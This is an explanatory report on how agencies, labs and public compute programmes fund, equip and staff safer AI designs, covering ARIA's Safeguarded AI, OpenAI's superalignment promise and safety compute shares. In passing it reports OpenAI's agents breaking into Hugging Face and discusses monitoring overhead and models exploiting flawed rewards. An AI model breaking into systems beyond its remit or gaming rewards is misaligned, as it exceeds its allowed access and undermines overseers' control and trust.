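The programme had separate parts for tools, machine learning and applications. In June 2025, ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning part (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025), which it would fund with a single £18 million grant, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget. The winner would train AI systems to write world models, search for proofs and produce controllers that a checker could verify. It had to be a British non-profit with very good security and at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security.

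ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities he needed would "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA seems to have made this decision around the application deadline of 1 October and explained it publicly on 28 November.

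A specialized project can lose its value quickly. Suppose a project with a two-year grant makes a model three times as good at writing proofs as the general models of the day, and general models double their ability every eight months. The general models would catch up in about 13 months (8 × log₂ 3). The team could keep its lead by repeating its training on each new frontier model, but it would have to pay for that every time.

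Dalrymple's expectation was reasonable for proof search. Google DeepMind had already trained AlphaProof to write formal mathematical proofs, and several other companies were working on the same problem. The expectation was less reasonable for the verifiable controllers, because a company that sells a general-purpose assistant has little reason to train small neural networks whose behaviour engineers can formally verify. That work may not happen without dedicated funding, and ARIA could perhaps have kept a smaller grant for it.

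The agency instead moved the £18 million to its tools for writing models and checking proofs. Frontier progress makes these tools more useful, because better AI models can do more with them. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the tools in training. A proof covers every case in the specification, so a reward for producing one is much harder to exploit than a reward for passing a set of tests. If companies trained this way, ARIA would influence the training objective of frontier models at very low cost. No leading developer is publicly known to have used ARIA's tools in training.

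### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Nine teams started work on the applications part in April 2025, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish but cancelled the next stage, in which a few of them would have built full products. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress in frontier AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects the public much less if anyone can get a comparable model without going through it.

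Nora Ammann then replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break into. It still depends somewhat on the prevailing paradigm, since AI agents will do much of the work. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, including after a change of paradigm.

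Formal verification, or proving mathematically that software meets its specification, used to be extremely slow. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, cites seL4, a small operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. AI is already reducing that labour. On a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

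ARIA planned to give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, a separate group of professional hackers attacks it for a week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting Android devices. ARIA said it would decide on a further batch of proposals by 30 November. The theoretical work also continues, and ARIA lists 22 projects, many of them in abstract mathematics.

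This work could be worth funding. A secure container for AI agents is useful whatever architecture the agents have, and it doesn't require competitors to accept a slower kind of AI. But Safeguarded AI has largely stopped trying to change how developers deploy frontier models, and it hasn't visibly affected what they build.

### DARPA's record

ARIA's new direction follows a successful DARPA programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led the programme, which aimed to use formal methods to build vehicle software without the bugs that hackers usually exploit. One of its main contracts, for aircraft, was worth about $18 million.

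Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe a test of this kind in *The HACMS program*. The programme began by giving professional hackers six weeks to attack the original vehicles, with full access to the vehicles' source code. The hackers took over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending their own commands. Researchers then rewrote much of the software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would reject any malformed or unauthenticated message. Sixteen months into the project, the hackers had another six weeks and couldn't break in. They weren't allowed to attack the hardware or touch the aircraft, and the proofs offered no protection against radio jamming. The new version also had only about 80 per cent of the original's waypoint navigation.

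Verified software later survived attacks on a full-sized helicopter as well. But *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* argues that formal methods, though useful in principle, have never really become useful in practice. HACMS showed that an agency can prove a design works without making it the industry standard. The cost of verification held back adoption, and AI may now remove that obstacle for reasons that have little to do with DARPA. HACMS also verified conventional programs, whose correct behaviour engineers could specify, whereas nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose language model.

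DARPA came closer to redesigning AI itself with Explainable AI (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021 and reportedly cost around $70 million. Its teams tried to make AI systems easier to understand without making them much less accurate. Some changed what deep networks learned, some used models with a more readable structure, and others developed ways to explain existing models. One such method, RISE, hides random parts of an image to find which ones affect a classifier's answer.

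In a 2021 retrospective, XAI's managers reported that people generally preferred systems that provided explanations. Explanations were most helpful on difficult tasks and when the AI was wrong, but no method suited every user and task. The programme helped establish explainability as a field of research. None of its new designs became the basis of frontier models, which were by then large transformers trained on far more data than XAI's teams used.

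DARPA's Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme, announced in 2022, funds systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic. DARPA hopes these systems will cope better with unfamiliar situations and be easier to verify. The programme's main test is military surveillance by autonomous systems. Its total cost isn't clear from DARPA's announcement. No leading developer is known to have adopted a design from the programme for its main models.

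Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, funds several competing teams at once and drops the weaker ones at each stage, which reduces the risk of choosing the wrong design at the start. Its Next Frontier AI competition is for European teams with alternatives to scaling up today's models. However, the competition's main purpose is to make Europe more competitive, and a winning design could be easier or harder to oversee than a transformer.

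### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The best-known case of a government backing a single AI design is Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, which had industrial aims and no particular focus on safety. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) on it between 1982 and 1992.

The project's researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, from the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer infers that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Computers of the time made roughly 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences per second. The researchers wanted to build machines with many processors working in parallel that could make 100 million to 1 billion.

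They reached the lower end of that range, but hardly anyone wanted the machines. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, but few people took it.

One explanation is that ordinary computers improved too quickly. If a special machine starts with a 20-fold speed advantage and ordinary chips get 50 per cent faster every year, the advantage is gone in a little over seven years. Companies could also run their existing software on ordinary computers.

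Others blame the choice of logic programming. Experts' knowledge proved hard to write down as rules, and systems built from rules often failed on cases their designers hadn't foreseen. To make programs run well in parallel, the researchers had also given up the automatic search through alternatives that made earlier logic languages attractive for AI. Defenders answer that the press invented the project's more spectacular goals, such as computers that converse like people, and that the project trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists.

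The hardware can't fully explain the result, because researchers later released a version of the project's language for ordinary computers and it didn't catch on either. Customers evidently had too little use for this kind of programming, however fast it ran. The project did meet some of its technical goals, as its defenders say, but those goals didn't include making a product that many people needed.

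Japan stayed with its design for a decade, while ARIA abandoned a large part of its plan in about a year and a half. ARIA's approach wastes less money on a losing design but could end support for a good one too early. A director who cancelled whatever seemed likely to fall behind might well have stopped CIFAR's neural network programme in 2008, four years before its decisive result.

### Whether subsidies change which technology wins

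Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can deliberately replace a harmful technology with a safer but less competitive one. They point out that plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones mainly because plastic was cheaper, even though people had looked for a substitute partly out of concern for elephants. Inventors and governments take credit for such changes, but the market might have produced them anyway. On this view, people should work on safeguards for the existing technology, or on laws against its worst uses.

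Solar power is the usual reply. The price of a technology often follows a learning curve,

P = P₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

where P₀ is the price when producers have made a total of Q₀ units, P is the price when they have made Q, and b measures how fast they learn. At Sandberg's figure of 20 per cent per doubling, b is about 0.32. Between 1976 and 2019, the world's total solar capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to about 580 gigawatts, nearly 21 doublings. The price of solar modules fell from about $106 per watt to $0.38, after inflation. That works out at about 24 per cent per doubling.

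A learning curve doesn't show that subsidies caused the fall, because people also buy more panels when they are cheaper. A 2018 study by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik attributed about 60 per cent of the decline between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity. Solar still supplies a small share of the world's total energy and has not solved climate change, but the subsidies very probably made it competitive years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

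The harder question is whether AI resembles solar power. Suppose a safer design costs four times as much as its rival, its total use doubles every year, and each doubling cuts its cost by 20 per cent. If the rival's cost stays the same, the safer design catches up in a little over six years, after a 74-fold increase in total use. If the rival's cost also falls by 20 per cent a year, the safer design remains four times as expensive. If the rival's cost halves every year, the safer design is about 16 times as expensive after three years.

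Subsidized alternatives to fossil fuels competed with a rival whose cost had no comparable long-term decline, but a safer AI design has to catch up with frontier models that are improving quickly. ARIA encountered a version of this problem when general models overtook the specialized ones it was about to fund. A subsidy has a better chance of closing the gap if the safer design can use the same chips, data and training methods as its rival, because it will then share in much of the rival's progress.

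Solar also had customers who would pay a high price for it long before it could compete with coal, including satellite operators and people far from a power line. Dalrymple hoped to find similar customers for verified AI in fields where unreliability was keeping companies from using AI at all, such as power grids and medical devices. Governments could help by buying verified systems for their own infrastructure. These sales would pay for a better design in those fields, but they would put pressure on the makers of general-purpose models only if the same methods also worked for systems with no narrow task to specify.

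## Compute for safety and academic researchers

Researchers need computing time as well as salaries to test a new AI design properly. A design that looks good in a small model has to keep its advantage in several larger ones before a developer will risk a flagship product on it. Whoever allocates computing time therefore strongly influences which alternatives get a fair test.

### Why small tests aren't enough

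Developers usually compare designs by training each one at a series of sizes and extending the trend. A model's avoidable error, meaning the part that more training could remove, tends to fall with training compute C roughly as

E = E₀ × (C / C₀)^(−b)

where E₀ is the error at a small starting size C₀, and b measures how quickly the design improves. Suppose that at 10^18 FLOP a new design has 3 per cent less avoidable error than a transformer, but that its b is 0.047 and the transformer's is 0.050. At 10^20 FLOP the new design is still about 1.7 per cent ahead. The two draw level at about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. By 10^26 FLOP the new design is 2.5 per cent behind, which makes it equivalent to a transformer trained with about 40 per cent less compute.

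Small tests can also make a good design look bad. Engineers have spent years finding the best settings for transformers, and a new architecture needs its own search, which takes many extra training runs. If the aim is a more alignable model, researchers must also check that it is still easier to oversee after it is scaled up and trained with reinforcement learning.

One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training, can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at its peak. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, a run of 10^20 FLOP takes one chip about 69 hours. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 hours, and one of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000. A university group with eight such chips could finish the 10^22 run in about five weeks, but would need about ten years for the 10^24 run.

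Leading developers do have enough compute for such tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier Epoch estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. But an unusual idea competes for this compute with improvements to the existing design. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), one person familiar with OpenAI's research said that original work was hard to do there, especially outside the central teams. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute. Both could be right, since long-term research on transformers is also foundational.

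### OpenAI's 20 per cent promise

A company can protect safety research from this competition by reserving compute for it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The team apparently never received anything close to that. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said it got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budgets, which gave it far less than 20 per cent. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

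OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, and most of the evidence comes from people who had reason to be unhappy with the company. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the beginning. They disagree about the timing but agree that the team was short of compute. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

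The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it in the fourth year. According to OODA Loop, one team member thought the 20 per cent was for the team alone. But OpenAI had written that it was for solving the problem, and that many teams would contribute. That wording would have allowed the company to count safety work on its commercial models towards the 20 per cent.

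The promise was also limited to compute secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity then and tripled it every year, which is about how fast Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute budget to grow in 2026. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full by permanently giving the superalignment team 20 units, the team's share would have fallen to 6.7 per cent after one year and 0.7 per cent by mid-2026.

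More compute probably wouldn't have changed the architecture of OpenAI's models, because the team's published plan was about overseeing powerful systems, whatever their design. The team planned to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and to train deliberately misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them. In its best-known experiment, it trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model to see whether GPT-4 could outperform that model. Kahn's source said the shortage of compute held back more ambitious ideas. Those ideas might have improved the training of later models.

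### Safety's share of compute in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6 per cent of the compute used for AI research and 12 per cent of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

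Six per cent of Anthropic's research compute is a lot by outside standards. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If only a quarter of that was for AI research, safety's 6% share came to about $150 million in three months. The safety grants compared with frontier spending earlier total roughly the same amount, but over several years.

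One week may not be typical, and Anthropic classified the work itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The share also depends on what counts as safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12 per cent as going to "safety monitoring", a narrower category than safety research.

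OpenAI's most recent figure is harder to interpret. Chen told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety (*Media Monitor*, 2026). By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the company was monitoring far more of its own work. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about a fifth. If OpenAI monitored 50 of every 100 units of its computing work, monitoring would add 10 units, or about 9 per cent of the new total of 110. So Chen's figure could consist almost entirely of monitoring, with little additional safety research.

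Outsiders can also count what companies publish. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort research titles into safety, capabilities and other topics. The counts give some idea of a company's interests, but they don't measure how much compute each topic gets, because one paper may have used eight chips and another 8,000.

Some people want rules that set how much compute goes to safety. The AI Futures Project, for example, has proposed minimum shares for transparent safety research and for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where extra compute for safety should come from during rapid AI progress. In Gan's economic model, a laboratory divides its chips between customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers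 lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models, and the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous level of capability. Gan finds that it is better to take all the extra compute from customers if finishing the frontier models would improve services enough. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. In one version of the analysis, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent when customers give up compute early, or from 25 to 14 per cent when the initial risk is lower.

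These percentages depend on an assumed figure for how much risk an hour of safety computing removes, which nobody has measured. The result about timing may be more useful. OpenAI's promise allowed the company to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, but in Gan's model using it early is better, because the knowledge is then available when later systems arrive. Under the constant-share rules Gan tests, committing compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. That exception could matter because RLHF advanced both safety and capability.

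### What academics can use

University researchers have far less compute, which affects what they study. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), by Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University, surveyed 50 academics from 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources 3 out of 5 or lower, and only a tenth had access to H100s.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what academics could do with a few chips. EleutherAI originally trained its 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 64 chips in three days. Using more efficient software, Khandelwal and colleagues found that they could repeat this training on four chips in 18 days. A good engineer can therefore do much more training on a small budget. But the run took only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute at which the two designs in the earlier example match each other.

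*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that academics were training a shrinking share of large models and relying more on models that others had trained. A student can examine a finished model in an afternoon, while training a new one may take up their research group's computers for a month.

Compute isn't always the main limit on research. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), and more of them named talent than compute as a constraint on their projects. But researchers tend to plan projects they have the equipment for, so the survey may miss ideas they never seriously considered. The report also came out five months after ChatGPT, before the largest increases in frontier spending.

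### Public machines

Governments have responded with shared computers and programmes that give researchers free time on them. The largest American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched with other agencies and companies in January 2024. Researchers submit short proposals, and the pilot matches successful teams with a government supercomputer or credits donated by a company. Its first call was limited to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including interpretability and ways to check that models meet safety guarantees. Later calls covered many other subjects, and the programme doesn't appear to publish what share of its resources now goes to safety research.

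The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the NAIRR pilot's first six machines had a combined capacity equal to about 5,000 H100s. The pilot received only part of their time, which it had to divide among many projects. By mid-2025 it had supported more than 400 teams. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full NAIRR. In 2025 the National Science Foundation instead invited bids to run an operations centre for up to $35 million over five years, which is enough to keep a shared service running but far too little for a large new computer.

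Britain has concentrated more of its capacity in one computer, Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. It is part of the national AI Research Resource, which offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months through its entry-level route and has separate calls for larger projects. The government said in 2023 that its AI safety institute would have priority access, but doesn't seem to have published how much time the institute has used. The government plans to increase the AI Research Resource's capacity 20-fold by 2030.

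The European Union has selected 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support, mainly for start-ups and other small companies. Companies can apply for a small trial allocation, a fast route that offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, or a slower route that offers more. Scientists apply separately. Europe's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. The EU also wants to build up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The programme's main aim is competitiveness, and it doesn't appear to reserve a share for safety research.

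CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, has no capacity or allocation rules yet. A 2025 state law, better known for its rules on frontier developers, provided for a consortium to design the cluster for safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI. The consortium's work depended on funding from the legislature, and its report is due by 1 January 2027.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, has a much smaller budget. The National Science Foundation gave it $9 million to host large open-weight models on shared chips. Researchers send the server a short program that records or changes a model's internal activations, and the server runs it inside the model and returns the results. Many people can use the same copy of a model, so none of them has to load it on their own machine. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, needs 810 gigabytes of memory at two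 bytes per parameter, more than the combined memory of eight H100s.

The service exists for studying the insides of models, so most of its work is relevant to interpretability, whether or not the researchers care about safety. It makes existing models easier to study but wasn't built to train new ones.

### Isambard-AI and a frontier training run

The British government says Isambard-AI can do 21 exaFLOP (2.1 × 10^19 operations) per second. It can't train an ordinary model at that speed, because the figure assumes low-precision, 8-bit numbers and a mode that skips half the multiplications when a model's parameters follow a fixed pattern of zeros. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, and without skipping, each chip peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and all 5,448 chips together peak at about 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

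Training never reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported about 40 per cent for Llama 3.1. If a single project had all of Isambard-AI for 90 days at that efficiency, it could use

5,448 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. The table also shows how much compute typical allocations would provide on chips like Isambard-AI's.

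| Allocation or training run | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| UK entry-level allocation, 10,000 chip-hours | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| EU fast-route maximum, 50,000 chip-hours | 7 × 10^22 |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |

Isambard-AI would take more than seven years to do the computation used to train Grok 4, and frontier training runs have probably grown since. Doing part of the training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for V3, would shorten this somewhat. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is roughly the cost of Isambard-AI every two days.

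Frontier developers don't control all the world's AI chips, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies, which will rent it to anyone who can pay. In principle, a government could rent enough for one large test without building its own computer.

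### What public machines have trained

Researchers have used public supercomputers to train large models, but mostly conventional ones. The biggest example is probably Apertus, a transformer that Swiss universities trained on Alps, a national supercomputer with more than 10,000 GH200s. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. The universities released its data and training methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can study it unusually thoroughly. A team led by University College London used Isambard-AI to adapt Nvidia's Nemotron models to Welsh. Both projects are useful to the public, but neither tests a safer architecture.

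Public compute has also supported at least one rival to the ordinary transformer. Geiping and colleagues used 4,096 graphics processors on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to train a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Because the model ran its middle layers an average of 32 times per token, training took roughly 10^23 FLOP, more than either typical allocation in the table would allow. Korbak and colleagues later cited this design as an example of a threat to readable reasoning. No public evidence links the experiment to OpenAI's reported use of recurrent depth, but it gave every developer evidence that the technique worked in a model with several billion parameters.

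The compute was awarded for a promising idea, with no test of whether it would make AI easier to oversee. Open competition for computing time will often have this result, because better performance is easier to demonstrate in a proposal than better oversight. A public body that wanted to favour alignable designs would have to make alignability a criterion, as the NAIRR pilot did in its first call.

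Nobody appears to have used a public machine to train a design intended to be more alignable at close to the size of Apertus. Limited capacity only partly explains this. Isambard-AI could train one model with 10^24 FLOP in five or six days. Training both a new design and a comparable transformer at four sizes, from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, would take about 12 days, or 1.5 million chip-hours. That is 150 times the entry-level allocation but only about 3 per cent of the machine's annual capacity. In the earlier example, the new design would lead in every test below 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP but be about 1 per cent behind the transformer at 10^24 FLOP.

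## Hiring, departures and pressure from employees

Computing time is of little use without people who know how to train a large model, and much of that knowledge never appears in papers. People with this knowledge can take it to a new organization, refuse to use it for their employer, or stay and argue about what the employer should build. So far, staff at AI companies have used this leverage mostly to influence safety policy and the pace of development, and much less to influence design.

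### Laboratories founded by people who left

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They included Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led research showing that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and compute. Amodei has since said the group believed that more compute would keep making models better and that scaling also needed work on alignment. The founders therefore believed strongly in the existing paradigm, and the main skill they brought to Anthropic was scaling transformers.

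Anthropic changed how developers train models through constitutional AI, and it gave safety researchers another place to work at the frontier. But it is also a well-funded competitor that probably uses the same basic design as its rivals, which makes that design harder to displace.

Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in 2024 could turn out differently. His company, Safe Superintelligence, raised about $3 billion in its first year. In a 2025 interview he said that current models generalize much worse than people do, and that the company was trying a different technical approach. That suggests a new design, but his stated reason was mainly capability, and the company has published too little for anyone to judge whether its systems would be easier to oversee.

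Other safety staff joined companies with broader aims. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines six months later, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, also joined Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. The company's first product helped customers adapt existing open-weight language models.

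Yann LeCun's departure from Meta, which he announced in November 2025, is the clearest case of someone leaving to pursue a different paradigm. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to build systems based on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change after an action.

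In the design LeCun has proposed since 2022, a network turns what it observes into a state s, which is a list of numbers. A second network, f, predicts the next state from the current one and an action a:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

To act, the system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

Σₜ [task cost(sₜ) + guardrail cost(sₜ)]

Suppose a robot is carrying boiling water across a kitchen. The short route has a task cost of 2, but it passes close to a child, which adds a guardrail cost of 50. The long route has a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost, so the robot takes the long one. LeCun argues that such a system would be controllable because it can only look for plans that satisfy its guardrails.

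Safety was a minor part of his case for leaving. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and when he announced the company he emphasized understanding the physical world, memory, reasoning and planning. People could inspect the design's list of guardrails, but the system would plan in its internal numbers, without any text for an overseer to read. The guardrails would also depend on networks that can make mistakes, and a powerful search might find plans that exploit those mistakes, much as models exploit a flawed reward.

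LeCun's departure doesn't seem to have changed Meta's direction, and it removed the company's most prominent internal critic of language models. A departure can therefore strengthen the dominant design at the old employer even if it helps an alternative elsewhere.

### The superalignment departures

In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, and the company disbanded the superalignment team they had led. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about AI safety. Some had resigned, and OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. Only three of the ten substantive contributors to a superalignment grants announcement the previous December were still at the company.

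Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, but neither his complaint nor Leike's was about architecture.

OpenAI moved the remaining superalignment staff into its other research teams and set up a board committee on safety and security. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work. In July, OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness for catastrophic risks. According to a report that Obsolete cites, he was to work on AI reasoning. His successor stepped down less than a year later, and OpenAI then divided the preparedness work among several teams. None of these changes appears to have altered the design of OpenAI's models.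 Four months after the resignations, it released o1, which began the shift to reasoning models.

The departures had a clearer effect on what employees could say. Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticize OpenAI. After press coverage of its exit agreements, the company released most former staff from promises not to disparage it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for safe ways to raise concerns about risk. A 2025 California law gave some legal protection to frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic dangers.

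Withholding labour puts much more pressure on a company when nearly everyone does it at once. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer. The signers said they might leave for Microsoft. This was the strongest collective threat OpenAI's employees have made, and it restored Altman as chief executive within days.

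Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours thinks even smaller protests can work, because companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and be harder to recruit and retain. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he encourages employees to object loudly and sometimes resign. Fear of losing talent gives companies a good reason to listen, but how much they have to fear depends on who would leave. OpenAI was able to release o1 without most of its superalignment team, but would have found that much harder without the people who trained the model.

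Protests over military work show how difficult partial refusal is. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly 1,000 employees urging their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI. Google still announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a time, and later resigned. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she came to think petitions were inadequate and that employees should have gone on strike.

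### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance and other work. His comparable estimate for 2022 was about 400. These figures depend on which organizations and teams he counted as working on safety, and they could easily miss people in universities or in companies' ordinary engineering teams.

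Few of these people work on replacing the dominant design. LawZero, one of the largest groups trying to do so, has roughly 40 staff, equal to less than 4 per cent of McAleese's total.

Training programmes mostly prepare people to study existing kinds of AI model. MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley, pairs participants with experienced mentors for several months, often to work on interpretability, evaluations or methods of controlling AI agents. ARENA, a shorter course in London, teaches the engineering skills needed for such research. Newcomers usually learn on the models and tools their mentors already use, so these programmes also train people in the prevailing paradigm.

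Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, reported in 2025 that about 80 per cent of the programme's pre-2025 alumni were still working on AI safety and roughly 10 per cent were working on AI capabilities. Of the alumni in safety, 34 per cent were at non-profits, 27 per cent at companies, 15 per cent in universities and 6 per cent in government, while 18 per cent worked independently. So about one in five of all these alumni did safety work at a company. Some would have joined the field without MATS, so the programme is not responsible for all of these safety careers.

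A researcher at a frontier company can influence decisions that outsiders learn about only after a release, but the company can decide what that researcher works on, whom they may talk to, and whether they keep their job.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had not yet joined OpenAI when they began work on the 2025 request to preserve readable reasoning. After joining, they tried to turn the idea into joint commitments by several companies.

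According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it.

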